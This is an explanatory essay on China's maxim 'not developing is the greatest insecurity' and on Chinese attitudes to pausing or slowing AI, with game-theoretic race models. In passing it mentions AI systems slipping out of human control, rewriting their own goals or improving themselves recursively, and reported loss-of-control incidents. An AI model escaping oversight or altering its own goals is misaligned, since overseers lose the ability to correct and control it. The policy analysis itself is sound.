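# "Not developing is the greatest insecurity" and the limits on calls for an AI pause in China

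## What do the maxim, a pause and permitted discussion mean here?

Chinese officials and scientists say openly that people could lose control of artificial intelligence (AI), but they rarely say that China should therefore develop it more slowly. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned a World Economic Forum meeting in Dalian of "risks of losing control of technology", as translated in The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In December 2026 Gao Wen, a computer scientist on the national strategic advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount", according to Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down*, which cites the South China Morning Post. One explanation for this rests on the maxim "Not developing is the greatest insecurity."

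In Chinese the maxim is 不发展是最大的不安全 (*bu fazhan shi zuida de bu anquan*). Adding the character 才 makes it more emphatic, as in "it is failing to develop that is the greatest insecurity". That version appears in the headline of 财新网's *对话龚克* (2026), the business news outlet Caixin's interview with Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy. According to Caixin's summary, Gong argues that one cannot demand absolute safety and stand still until one has it, and he wants nimble regulation and ethical rules built into the engineering. So a person can hold the maxim and still want safeguards. Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, translates the maxim as "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". He calls it a long-standing Chinese Communist Party phrase and reports that scholars and policy advisers often invoke it when they discuss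 AI.

### One word for safety and security

The last word of the maxim is hard to translate. *Anquan* (安全) means freedom from danger, which English calls "safety" when the danger is an accident and "security" when it is an enemy. Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, writes "safety/security" when the context doesn't settle which is meant, and it often doesn't. The danger is clear in *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026), where Xinhua, the state news agency, translated Li Qiang's warning as one of "technological runaway". Official texts that refer to AI *anquan* in general leave the reader to work out which danger is meant.

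*Anquan* sometimes refers to safety from accidents. In July 2024 the Party's Third Plenum, a meeting of top leaders that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. The call appears in a passage on disaster relief, food and drug safety and biosafety, so Sheehan infers that the leaders meant large-scale threats to the public. But for years before that, senior leaders had used the same word in the phrase "ensure AI is safe/secure, reliable and controllable", and he thinks the context there pointed to national security and to China's sovereign control over the technology.

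Xi Jinping put both meanings under one heading in July 2026. According to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), the second of his four points to the World AI Conference in Shanghai was that AI must be secure and controllable. Under it he asked that AI always remain under human control, as a researcher worried about runaway systems would. He also urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a complaint about the restrictions rival states impose.

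*Anquan* can also mean the survival of the regime. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in the magazine China Cyberspace that AI could directly threaten the Party's hold on power, and he called for more Party control over it, the Hindi daily Amar Ujala reported in *'डर ना फैलाएं'* (2026). The rules for chatbots reflect the same concern. China Media Project, a research group that follows Chinese media and propaganda, examined the standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, released in March 2025. The standards list 31 main risks to *anquan*, starting with violations of "core socialist values", which include undermining national unity and endangering national security. Developers must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and refresh it monthly, and companies must file a model with the regulator before they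 can legally launch it in China.

China Media Project concludes from this that Western analysts, including Sheehan, have been too quick to hear their own concerns when Chinese institutions talk of AI safety. The warning about the word is sound, but it is weaker as an argument against Sheehan, because he and China Media Project are reading different documents. He points out himself that the plenum decision treats the content of generative AI in a separate section, so the clause on AI *anquan* is about something else. The meaning of *anquan* has to be judged separately in each text. Even technical writers run its senses together. The preface to *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report by the state information technology research institute 中国信息通信研究院, compares AI *anquan* with network *anquan* and data *anquan* in a single sentence, and finds the first harder to test and to defend.

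In the maxim, *bu anquan* negates *anquan* in all its senses, so a translator could faithfully write "Not developing is the greatest safety hazard." An engineer afraid of a model that resists shutdown would find that sentence absurd, but an official afraid of dependence on American technology would find "Not developing is the greatest threat to security" almost obvious. English translators choose "insecurity" or "security," which favors one sense where the Chinese leaves the meaning open.

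### Phrases that officials repeat

The maxim also sounds official. In China, an official formulation (提法, *tifa*) is a set phrase that the Party leadership fixes and expects officials and media to repeat. The one for this subject is "coordinating development and security" (统筹发展和安全), meaning that officials should pursue both goals together.

This phrase and its variants appear in Party theory, commentary on AI, diplomacy and scholarship. An article on the theory page of the Party's newspaper, People's Daily, 人民日报 (2025), traces the phrase through Xi's published writings on the economy to a longer form, "coordinating high-quality development and high-level security". It then tells readers to study Xi's speeches and carry out the leadership's instructions. Eight months later, the same newspaper used both halves of the longer form in the title of an essay on AI, 人民日报's *以高水平安全护航人工智能高质量发展* (2026),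 roughly "Escorting the high-quality development of AI with high-level security". 中国外交部's *全球人工智能治理倡议*, the Global AI Governance Initiative that China put forward in October 2023, asks all countries to give development and security equal weight (发展和安全并重). Yao Xu of Fudan University wrote *Balancing AI Innovation and Security in China*, 姚 (2025), for the English-language magazine Beijing Review. His institute announced the piece in Chinese with the same "equal weight" wording, and the English title translates *anquan* as "security".

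The duty to repeat extends to students as well as officials and professors. Xi introduced an "overall national security concept" in April 2014, and Chongqing Daily devoted a page to it for its tenth anniversary. On that page, 常 (2024) derives the concept from Marxist theory, and the editors' note describes a visit by the city's Party secretary to a team of university students who lecture on it. He encouraged them to tell "national security stories" in language that ordinary people understand.

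When so many people have reason to say a phrase, hearing it from one of them reveals little about what that person believes. Departures from the wording, and the choice of one approved phrase over another, reveal more. The leadership's formula does not rank its two goals, and the People's Daily article even quotes a Politburo meeting of August 2025 on the bottom line that development must not come at the cost of *anquan*. The maxim, by contrast, makes lack of development the worst *anquan* problem of all, so a speaker who chooses it over the formula has leaned toward development. Fixed wording does not by itself make the maxim an official formulation. An official text or a leader would have to use it, and the scholars and advisers whom Sheehan describes are not the leadership.

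### Five demands that pass for one

"Slowing down AI" is just as vague. A pause halts the development of AI above some level of capability, either for a time or until certain conditions are met. A slowdown lets development continue at a deliberately lower pace. Calls for either also differ in who must act and what must stop, which makes five separate demands in all. The examples of the first two are invented, and the rest come from the debate of 2025 and 2026.

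1. A unilateral Chinese pause. Beijing orders Chinese laboratories to stop training models above a set level, whatever American laboratories do.
2. A reciprocal pause. China and the United States both stop, on condition that each can verify that the other has stopped.
3. A general slowdown. Dario Amodei, who heads the American AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for deliberately pacing the most advanced AI.
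4. A prohibition on superintelligence, meaning systems that surpass humans across the board. An open letter that China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) describes called for a temporary "prohibition" of this kind, and some pioneers of AI supported it.
5. Limits on particular dangerous systems. Gao Wen would restrict systems that could exceed their original design limits or rewrite their own goals, and leave the rest of AI alone.

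These demands would affect China very differently. If China paused alone, its rivals would extend whatever lead they have. A reciprocal pause would freeze the gap if verification worked. A prohibition on superintelligence would have little effect this year on a laboratory that does not expect to build it soon, and Gao's limits would leave most of the industry untouched. Someone can therefore reject one demand and accept another without contradiction. Gao did so when he opposed the general slowdown and proposed limits of the fifth kind in the same discussion.

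Some proposals are harder to classify. Amodei's later essay, as Free Press Journal summarises it, includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors with little human involvement. This belongs with the fifth demand because it applies to one named process, even though the term "speed limit" suggests a slowdown. Other appeals fall outside the list. The Caixin interview with Gong Ke opens with a letter of 13 October 2026 from about 400 scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who asked for an international body to coordinate safeguards and incident reports for AI systems capable of cyberattacks. As described there, the request does not require anyone to develop AI more slowly. Similarly, Li Qiang warned in June that governance must keep pace with the technology, and he named better regulation as the remedy.

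Blurring the demands can also be useful, and may be deliberate. In March 2023 an open letter titled "Pause Giant AI Experiments" asked all laboratories to stop training the most powerful systems for at least six months. That is close to a reciprocal pause, though the letter did not make one laboratory's halt depend on another's. A few months later, *avoiding catastrophic risks for healthy development of ai* (2023), a statement on a Chinese research centre's website, ai-ethics-and-governance.institute, described the letter as "not aimed at impeding the development of AI" and as seeking its "steady and healthy development". This description keeps the signatories' worry but leaves out the pause they asked for, so a Chinese reader could endorse the letter on those terms without endorsing a pause.

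### Who may say what, and where

Permitted discussion means what people can publish in China without having it removed or being penalized. How much is permitted depends on who is speaking, in which outlet, in which language and to whom.

Coverage of Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and one of the country's best-known voices on AI risk, shows several of these grades. In January 2026 People's Daily printed a dialogue in Chinese between him and its commentator Peng Fei. Its title, *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why is the world paying attention to superintelligence?"), is a neutral question (彭 and 曾, 2026). Five weeks later China Daily, an English-language state newspaper, ran excerpts from what appears to be the same conversation. The headline, "Better slow than sorry", presented Zeng to foreign readers as an advocate of going slowly. The editors introduced the text with the open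 letter for a prohibition and added that the views were not necessarily the paper's own.

In November 2026, Zeng spoke in Chinese again, to Guangming Online at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. In 邢 (2026), *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”*, he said that strengthening safety is not meant to limit development, and he objected even to the idea that the two need balancing. He said research has shown that a model can become highly safe with no real loss in its ability to solve problems. The headline quotes him as saying that with safety one can have both the fish and the bear's paw, which reverses a saying from the philosopher Mencius.

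The evidence is too thin to conclude that Zeng says "slow" in English and "no limits" in Chinese. Editors write headlines, nearly nine months separate the China Daily text from the Wuzhen interview, and the interview was about development and safety in general, whereas the earlier conversation was about superintelligence. The 2023 statement on the pause letter, which was in English, also included the same reassurance about development. Language matters to the grading, but it does not explain all the differences between his statements.

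Chinese-language outlets can also ask whether AI development should slow down. On 1 October 2026, after the American company OpenAI had paused training of its newest models, People's Daily Online carried *失控事件频发，AI发展需要减速吗* (2026) ("With loss-of-control incidents so frequent, does AI development need to slow down?"), an article from the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). The article was prompted by an American company's trouble with its own systems, which makes the question easier to print than one about a Chinese laboratory. Caixin's weekly magazine had already published an editorial whose title advises holding to a safety bottom line over calling for a slowdown. Outlets can therefore discuss the topic, and any limit must be on what answers are given or who gives them.

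What people can say about AI risk depends a good deal on their standing. Sheehan observes that senior scientists often carry more weight in Chinese policy debates than their American peers, because the government fills its advisory bodies with academics and consults them on policy. Chinese executives are less eager and less able to shape public debate than American ones. Gao Wen is the only scientist to have led the Politburo in a study session on AI. A person in that position can describe catastrophic risks and still sound like a loyal adviser. Chen Yixin could write that AI threatens the Party's rule because he is the minister in charge of preventing such threats, and because he called for more Party control. If an outsider made the same prediction without that call, readers would think he wanted the Party to lose power.

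An academician who writes for an English-language newspaper has some protection, because the readers are mostly foreigners and an editor has approved the text. An anonymous user of Weibo, China's large microblogging platform, addresses the Chinese public and has no editor to share the blame, and the platform can delete the post or close the account. A deleted post may survive in a screenshot, but outsiders can't count the paragraphs that an academician never wrote or that an editor cut before printing.

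## Where does the maxim come from, and how official is it?

The maxim is official wording, at least in national security policy. *新时代的中国国家安全* ("China's national security in the new era"), a central government white paper published by the State Council Information Office on 12 May 2025, contains the exact sentence "not developing is the greatest insecurity" (不发展是最大的不安全). So far, no official Chinese document on AI has turned up that contains it. The people who apply it to AI are mostly scholars and advisers, who take it from an older argument about economic growth.

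### From economic growth to national security

In January and February 1992 Deng Xiaoping, who held no formal office, toured southern China to revive market reforms that more cautious leaders had slowed. In the talks that close the third volume of his *Selected Works*, he told local officials that "development is the hard truth" (发展才是硬道理). He didn't mention *anquan* (security or safety), but his reasoning was close to the maxim's. He argued that stability and coordination are relative, and that officials who grow too careful will miss their chance, as a boat going upstream drifts back once it stops moving forward.

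Xi Jinping brought *anquan* into the formula on 21 May 2014, at a Shanghai summit of the Conference on Interaction and Confidence-Building Measures in Asia, a security forum. For most Asian countries, he said, "development is the greatest security" (发展就是最大安全) and the master key to the region's security problems. The speech was diplomacy addressed to governments with poor populations, and the remedies he named were better livelihoods and a smaller gap between rich and poor. Earlier in the speech, he had explained "sustainable" security as giving development and security equal weight. Xi evidently saw no conflict between the two phrases, though they now seem to support different priorities.

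The maxim turns Xi's sentence into a negative. "Development is the greatest security" recommends growth, whereas "not developing is the greatest insecurity" warns against stopping and puts the blame on whoever holds development back. (Whether the warning follows from the recommendation is a separate question.)

Xi came closer to the subject of AI on 19 April 2016, when he spoke about cybersecurity to officials, scientists and internet executives. He said that dependence on others for core technology was "our greatest hidden danger" (最大的隐患). He also called security the precondition of development and development the guarantee of security, and he warned against pursuing absolute security regardless of cost. Gong Ke made much the same complaint about AI in his Caixin interview ten years later. But the greatest danger Xi named was dependence, not slow development. A company that builds models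 quickly on imported chips is still insecure in the sense he meant.

The leadership's standing formula, "coordinating development and security", developed alongside these remarks, partly to correct the thinking behind them. The Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Party texts for American readers, says in *Uphold the Integration of Development and Security* that reform-era officials followed slogans such as "development is the solution to all of our problems". Their superiors judged them by local economic growth. By the time Xi took power, the side effects included corruption, pollution and inequality, and some in the security services saw growth itself as a source of danger.

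According to the editors, Xi described the coordination of development and security as a core part of his security thinking in 2014, but the phrase entered economic planning only in the late 2010s. The Party's top leadership endorsed it as a principle of development at the fifth plenum of the 19th Central Committee, which met in October 2020 (the editors say 2021). In early 2022 the Party sent its committees a manual of about 150 pages on national security, with a chapter on the phrase. The editors say the Party included the chapter because many officials were struggling to carry out the idea.

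According to the manual, growth is not enough to ensure security, because development and better living standards "are not everything" and don't alone decide whether people support the Party. Officials had long relied on development to advance security, and now they must also use security to protect development. The maxim belongs to the older part of this doctrine and made most sense when, as the Center for Strategic Translation puts it, the Party saw no distinction between securing China and growing its economy.

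### The white paper of 2025

The maxim appears in the fourth part of the white paper, under a heading about balancing development and security. The white paper calls high-quality development the first priority and argues that when development and reform stall, security becomes hard to achieve and its foundations weaken. It also says that high-quality development is impossible without high-level security, and it expands Deng's slogan that development is a hard truth by adding that security is one too. In a passage on the economy, it concedes that a country has no fewer problems after it develops than before.

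The white paper also directs the argument at foreign governments, describing China's right to development as a red line of national security and objecting to export controls, unilateral sanctions and tariffs. In that context, "not developing" could result from foreign restrictions as well as from excessive caution by Chinese officials. Elsewhere the paper admits that others still control some of China's key technologies, which was Xi's worry in 2016.

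AI comes up several times, though never in the same sentence as the maxim. The drafters list it as one of twenty fields of national security. In a section on emerging technologies, they promise a system for supervising and evaluating AI *anquan*, on the principle that development and security deserve equal weight. A few paragraphs after the maxim, under the same heading, they call many technologies double-edged, promise to advance new ones "actively and prudently" (积极而稳慎), and say that China is speeding up legislation on AI, biotechnology and self-driving vehicles.

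I think this layout is only weak evidence that the maxim covers AI. The promise of AI legislation falls under the heading that the maxim opens, but when the drafters came to AI itself, they wrote of equal weight and prudence. They could easily have repeated the maxim's stronger wording.

The maxim is therefore official but lacks the standing of an official formulation. Sheehan was already calling it a long-standing Party phrase in 2024, so the drafters probably did not coin it. It has a supporting line in a government paper, whereas "coordinating development and security" has a plenum's endorsement, a chapter in a Party manual and frequent use by Xi. Officials can safely repeat the maxim, but there is no sign that the leadership expects them to.

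### Who has applied it to AI?

The table lists the main statements related to the maxim, in date order. A "variant" makes nearly the same claim about *anquan* in other words, and a "paraphrase" shares only the general idea.

| Date | Speaker and rank | Outlet or occasion | Wording | Match | About AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1992 | Deng Xiaoping, retired leader | Talks in southern China | 发展才是硬道理 ("development is the hard truth") | Paraphrase | No |
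| 21 May 2014 | Xi Jinping, Party general secretary and president | Asian security summit, Shanghai | 发展就是最大安全 ("development is the greatest security") | Variant | No |
| 19 April 2016 | Xi Jinping | Symposium on cybersecurity | 核心技术受制于人是我们最大的隐患 ("dependence on others for core technology is our greatest hidden danger") | Paraphrase | No |
| By 2024 | Scholars and policy advisers, unnamed | Reported by Sheehan | "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security" (his translation) | Exact sentence, in English | Yes |
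| November 2024 | Zhang Ming, deputy director of a state research institute | Speech to an economists' society | "Development is the greatest security" (published translation) | Variant | No |
| March 2025 | Zhou Hongyi, company founder and political adviser | Attributed remark | The biggest AI risk is falling behind (Chinese wording untraced) | Paraphrase | Yes |
| 12 May 2025 | State Council Information Office | White paper on national security | 不发展是最大的不安全 | Exact sentence | No |
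| 2026 | Gong Ke, head of an AI strategy institute | Headline of an interview in Caixin | 不发展才是最大的不安全 | Variant, with 才 added | Yes |

Nobody in the table uses the maxim about AI while speaking for the government. It is unclear who first applied it to AI. Sheehan's account shows that a group was in the habit of doing so by 2024, a year before the white paper, but doesn't name who began it. Gao Wen's "development is paramount", which the Russian site 72news.ru also carried in December 2026, ranks development first but doesn't make the maxim's claim about *anquan*.

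Official texts on AI make related points in other words. In October 2018 Xi told the Politburo that faster development of AI would help decide whether China could seize the opportunities of a new technological revolution, and he also asked for AI to be safe, reliable and controllable. In September 2024 a national cybersecurity standards committee published an AI Safety Governance Framework that gives development and security equal weight and makes innovation the "first priority" (第一要务). The white paper applies the same term to high-quality development just before the maxim, in the same sentence, but the framework does not include the part about insecurity.

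Ministers and scholars also make arguments about AI that don't rely on the maxim. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, called for more Party control, citing political stability, defence against cyberattacks and disinformation, and military rivalry with countries such as the United States, Amar Ujala reported. *A Reshaped World?*, written by scholars at Huaqiao University after the release of ChatGPT, argues that leadership in AI would shape the distribution of power among states through technical standards, productivity and control of information. This gives readers a reason to fear falling behind even if they have never heard the maxim.

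### What were its users arguing against?

Named speakers who use the maxim are usually arguing against excessive caution within China. The clearest example is a speech by Zhang Ming, the second-ranking official of a finance institute within the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. In October 2024, Zhang attended a symposium on the economy chaired by Premier Li Qiang. The following month, Pearls and Irritations' *Deputy Director of CASS Institute of Finance warns against excessive security concerns* carried a translation of the speech, his closing address to the China Society of World Economics.

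Zhang warned his colleagues about "pan-securitization", or treating every question as one of security. He said that whenever China concentrates on development, Washington may deliberately create geopolitical tension to draw China's attention back to security, much as the American "Star Wars" missile-defence programme had distracted the Soviet Union. He argued that China should not sacrifice development for security, because for "a large developing country like China" development is the greatest security. Deng had introduced his own "hard truth" with nearly the same words about a large developing country.

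In the rest of the speech, Zhang called for more flexible diplomacy, economic stimulus, more room for private companies and a unified national market. He mentioned AI only as a field that economists might combine with their own. His argument is about how much the security authorities should interfere with the economy, though it could easily be applied to AI regulation. Zhang could hold it and still favour strict rules for a technology he thought might escape human control.

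The white paper gives such critics some official support. It says that a broad conception of security does not mean treating everything as a security matter, let alone pursuing absolute security. An economist who complains of pan-securitization can therefore claim to be defending the doctrine against officials who misapply it.

Zhou Hongyi, who founded the cybersecurity company 360, sits on the national committee of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), an advisory body whose members meet every March and submit proposals to the government. Accounts of the March 2025 meeting credit him with saying that the biggest AI risk is falling behind, and place the remark among warnings against overregulation. The attribution may be unreliable, because his long interview in the Chinese edition of Global Times that month contains no such line.

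In the interview, Zhou does argue in detail for lighter rules. *四位全国政协委员畅谈2025科技新趋势* (马, 樊 and colleagues, 2025) reports his view that "hallucinations", the false statements that language models produce with confidence, are not entirely a safety problem. He thinks they come from the same ability to connect unrelated things that makes a model clever, and that they matter greatly for reaching human-level AI. He accepts that they are a serious problem in medicine, law and finance, where he would have models check their answers against specialist databases and live information.

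Zhou proposed "flexible regulation" (柔性监管), modelled on the safe-harbour principle that protects internet platforms. Under his proposal, if a model makes an ordinary mistake through hallucination, regulators should give the company a chance to correct it before shutting down the service. He hoped that more companies could then repeat the success of DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had drawn worldwide attention that winter. China Daily's *Two sessions* (2025) gave the same position in English, that nobody should restrict the creativity of large models simply for the sake of accuracy.

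Zhou had emphasized security more a year earlier. In China Daily's *CPPCC member urges focus on AI security* (2024), he urged China to give security more importance while it caught up in AI, and cited OpenAI's video generator Sora as evidence of the American lead. The two positions are compatible, and he also spoke at length about danger in the 2025 interview. He warned that an attack on AI agents connected to a company's systems could lead to harmful emails or a stopped production line. He wanted government support for companies that offer complete AI security packages, and an industry alliance to test and promote their products. As the founder of a security company, he had a commercial interest in these measures, and wide deployment of AI under light rules would also enlarge his market.

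Fear of falling behind was common among the advisers that spring. In the same Global Times feature, Zhang Yunquan, a computing researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, compared a 200-exaflop cluster at Elon Musk's xAI with the largest one publicly reported in China, at 6.6 exaflops. He called this a gap of two orders of magnitude, although by his figures it is about thirtyfold. He proposed building more high-end computing centres and concentrating resources on the leading model companies. Another adviser, Li Jinghong, called for quicker passage of an AI "promotion" law (人工智能促进法) to create a better environment for innovation, according to *聚焦2025全国两会* (清华新闻, 2025), a page of Tsinghua University's news service.

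Qi Xiangdong, who chairs the cybersecurity company Qi An Xin and belongs to the same national committee, put the stress on security. He told 中国电子报 (2026), an electronics industry newspaper, that innovation without security cannot go far or go steadily. He said AI guardrails were very necessary and asked for clear compliance limits and protection throughout an AI product's life. Like Zhou, Qi sells security products, so he too has a commercial interest in what he emphasizes. But his interview shows that a political adviser could talk about AI in March 2026 without putting development first. Neither he nor Zhou proposed slowing AI development.

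### The rules of 2023

The best-documented case of development prevailing in Chinese AI regulation happened two years before the white paper. On 11 April 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for generative AI and asked for comments. The final version, the Interim Measures, was considerably easier on companies. It came out on 13 July and took effect on 15 August.

The draft required generated content to be true and accurate, which no developer of language models could guarantee. Under the final text, providers must instead take effective measures to make content more accurate and reliable. The draft also held providers responsible for guaranteeing the truthfulness, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, whereas the final text requires only measures to improve these qualities.

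The final version also drops the draft's three-month deadline for providers to retrain a model that had produced forbidden content so that it would not happen again, though it still mentions retraining as a remedy. It removes the draft's own fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, but regulators can still penalize providers under existing laws and order a service suspended. The final version explicitly exempts companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China. It also adds provisions encouraging domestic innovation in algorithms and chips, and the sharing of computing power.

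There is no evidence that the maxim caused any of this. It appears in neither version, and the final text cites the "equal weight" principle instead. Two other influences are easier to document. On 28 April, less than three weeks after the draft was published, the Politburo called for attention to developing general-purpose AI and for an environment that favours innovation, while also asking officials to guard against risks. The internet regulator, which had published the draft alone, also issued the final rules with six other bodies. These included the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries, all of which have reasons to want a strong AI sector.

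Regulators had dropped the demand for guaranteed accuracy two years before Zhou made his proposal in 2025. He was asking them to go further in the same direction, and above all to be more reluctant to use their remaining power to close services.

The regulators relaxed the rules on factual accuracy, deadlines and fines to favor development, but kept the Party's control of political speech. Both the April draft and the July version require generated content to reflect core socialist values and forbid content that incites subversion of state power. Services able to influence public opinion or mobilize people still need a security assessment and must register their algorithms. The April draft did not limit how capable a model could become or how fast a company could train the next one, so the July version had no such limits to remove.

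## What does the maxim prove about pausing AI?

The maxim gives a conclusion and no premises. When someone applies it to AI, the reasoning behind it probably runs like this:

1. Strong states coerce weak ones.
2. AI will largely decide which states are strong.
3. China's rivals will keep developing AI whatever China does.
4. So if China stops, it will become weak and others will coerce it.
5. That would be worse than anything AI itself is likely to do to China.
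6. So stopping is the greatest danger.

The claims about coercion, AI and rivals are factual, so evidence could show they are wrong. The comparison in step 5 is partly factual, because it depends on how likely an AI disaster is. But it also contains a value judgement about how bad foreign pressure would be compared with a disaster that strikes everyone, including the rival. Analysts who agree on every forecast could still disagree about that judgement.

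Recent history supports the claim about coercion. In January 2025 the United States published export rules meant to deny China advanced AI chips, model weights and cloud services, as Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025) recount in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the nuclear analogy trap").

Su and Jia, who teach public affairs at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, are less sure that leadership in AI decides who is strong. They argue that it also matters how far a technology spreads through the economy, and that electrification took 50 years to raise productivity. Many theorists hold instead that power goes to the state that first masters the leading technology of its age, as Britain did with steam-powered textiles. If Su and Jia are right, a country could trail the best laboratories by some months and still gain most of the strength that AI offers. They also warn that concentrating resources on AI could make a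 country miss the next important technology, so "development" in the maxim need not mean AI development.

An argument against a pause depends most on the claim that rivals will keep developing AI. American laboratories may well do so if China stops alone. But a reciprocal pause is a proposal for rivals to stop too, so assuming that they will carry on does not refute it.

### Three relations between development and security

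In *理论视野下的安全与发展* ("Security and development in theoretical perspective"), Jie Dalei, an associate professor of international relations at Peking University, distinguishes three relations between security and development. He is writing about national policy in general and mentions neither the maxim nor AI.

Development and security can support each other. Development supports security because wealth is "latent power", a phrase Jie takes from the theorist John Mearsheimer. Security supports development because no economy could function in the lawless state of nature that Thomas Hobbes imagined. The maxim strongly states only that development supports security. Jie remarks that if the two goals only supported each other, nobody would need to coordinate them. The leadership's formula, "coordinating development and security", therefore implies that the goals can also conflict, which the maxim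 leaves out.

That conflict is Jie's second relation, the trade-off. Resources are limited, and each additional unit devoted to development or security tends to achieve less than the one before. He cites the Soviet Union, which put too much into arms and heavy industry and suffered for it in the long run. He also notes that spare capacity makes an economy more resilient but less efficient.

An AI laboratory has to divide its chips between training a stronger model and testing the one it has. The maxim doesn't help with this choice, because it means only that having no development at all is the worst case. Even if that is true, the next thousand chips could still do more for China's security in testing than in training.

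Jie's third relation is strategic interaction over time. When a state grows strong, others may feel threatened, fairly or not, and try to hold back its development. The American export rules fit this account as well as they fit the maxim. They are an example of a stronger state coercing a weaker one, but they also show how progress can provoke coercion.

Jie adds that a state's idea of security expands as it develops. A state can therefore become stronger and feel less secure. It begins by protecting its territory, then tries to shape its surroundings, and may end by trying to remake other countries, as he thinks the United States did between 1821 and 2005.

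### A worked example with two states

The following numbers are illustrative, not estimates. Two equally advanced states each choose whether to continue developing AI at full speed or to slow down. A state's payoff is +4 if it is ahead, −4 if it is behind and 0 if the two are level. An AI accident would reduce each state's payoff by 20. The probability of an accident is 0.30 if both continue, 0.20 if only one does and 0.05 if both slow down.

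If both continue, each expects to lose 0.30 × 20 = 6. If both slow down, each expects to lose 1. If only one continues, each expects to lose 4 from an accident. The state that continues also gains 4 from its lead, for a total of 0, while the other loses another 4, for a total of −8.

Suppose you govern one of these states. If the other continues, you get −6 by continuing and −8 by slowing down. If the other slows down, you get 0 by continuing and −1 by slowing down. Continuing is better in both cases. The other government reasons the same way, so both continue and get −6, although both would prefer the −1 they would get if both slowed down.

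Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither side can change course alone without losing out, but both would gain by changing together. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report for the American research organization RAND, describes the United States and China this way.

If the value of position falls from 4 to 1 and the accident stays the same, slowing down becomes the better choice whatever the other state does. For values between 2 and 3, each state does best by copying the other.

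| Value of being ahead | Both continue | Both slow | Continuing alone | Slowing alone | Best reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −6 | −1 | 0 | −8 | Continue in either case |
| 2.5 | −6 | −1 | −1.5 | −6.5 | Do what the other does |
| 1 | −6 | −1 | −3 | −5 | Slow down in either case |

A more harmful accident has the same effect. With position worth 4, copying the other side becomes the best reply once the harm from an accident exceeds about 27. Above 40, slowing down is best whatever the other side does. So the argument for racing depends on how much a lead is worth compared with the shared danger, which the maxim doesn't establish.

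Several writers place the real race in the middle row. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call it a "trust dilemma". They accept the assumption that makes racing attractive to the United States, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. But they argue that if this is true, a race is also extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the systems.

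A philosophy teacher reaches a similar result in *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong. In the post's model, one racer is as likely to cause the catastrophe as two. If the catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma once the probability of catastrophe passes 10 percent. If it is only as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50 percent.

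If one racer is as dangerous as two in the example with position worth 4 and an accident worth −20, slowing alone gives −10 and is still worse than racing. It would be worse however bad an accident was, because slowing alone would not make one less likely. But if the other state slows down, you now do better by slowing down too (−1 against −2), so mutual restraint is stable.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contains the model most favourable to racing. If the winner takes nearly everything, the size of the shared catastrophe does not affect the decision, and rational players deploy early even when they expect to be worse off for it. This is an extreme form of step 5 of the maxim's argument. It depends on the winner leaving little for whoever comes later, which Su and Jia doubt because they expect AI to spread widely.

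The two-state example also omits the medicine, growth and public services that AI might bring even if neither state gets ahead, which a defender of the maxim would want included. If these benefits are worth more than 5 to each state that continues, and a state that slows down loses them, both states prefer the race to a mutual slowdown.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses payoffs of this kind. When there is no risk of ruin, two players who always take the unsafe option do better than two who always take the safe one. The safe pair does better only once the maximum risk exceeds about 13 percent. Someone who thinks the danger is well below such a threshold can reject even a perfectly verified pause without contradiction, but their reason is a judgement about risk, not the maxim.

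### Stopping alone and stopping together

The maxim is right, at most, about stopping AI development alone. Its argument assumes that rivals continue. In the example, with position worth 4, continuing then yields −6 and slowing down yields −8, which is the worst outcome in the table and so "the greatest insecurity". The argument does not cover the choice between continued development by all sides (−6) and a reciprocal slowdown (−1).

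Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, derive formulas for how bad a catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. They assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. For two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race, both fairly sure that superintelligence is possible, the formulas give these results:

- If the rival pauses too, a pause is the better choice once a catastrophe would cost about 1.6 times what a safe win is worth.
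- If the rival keeps racing, a catastrophe would have to cost about 8.9 times as much as a safe win is worth.
- If the winner's advantage is 30 percent smaller, the two figures fall to about 0.8 and 5.9.

The paper is a preprint, and two of its authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2025 call for a prohibition on superintelligence. Its exact numbers depend on assumptions nobody can check. But in each case the demand on a state that pauses alone is several times higher, which is a more careful version of the maxim's point.

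A promise by both sides doesn't remove the temptation to cheat. In the example, a state that secretly continues while the other slows down gets 0 instead of −1. If the other side discovers this in time and resumes its own programme, both return to −6. Cheating therefore has a worse expected result than keeping the promise when the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

Using other illustrative payoffs, the economist Gan finds in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) that a chance of about 32 percent is enough. Each country's monitoring costs must also be no higher than its gains from the agreement.

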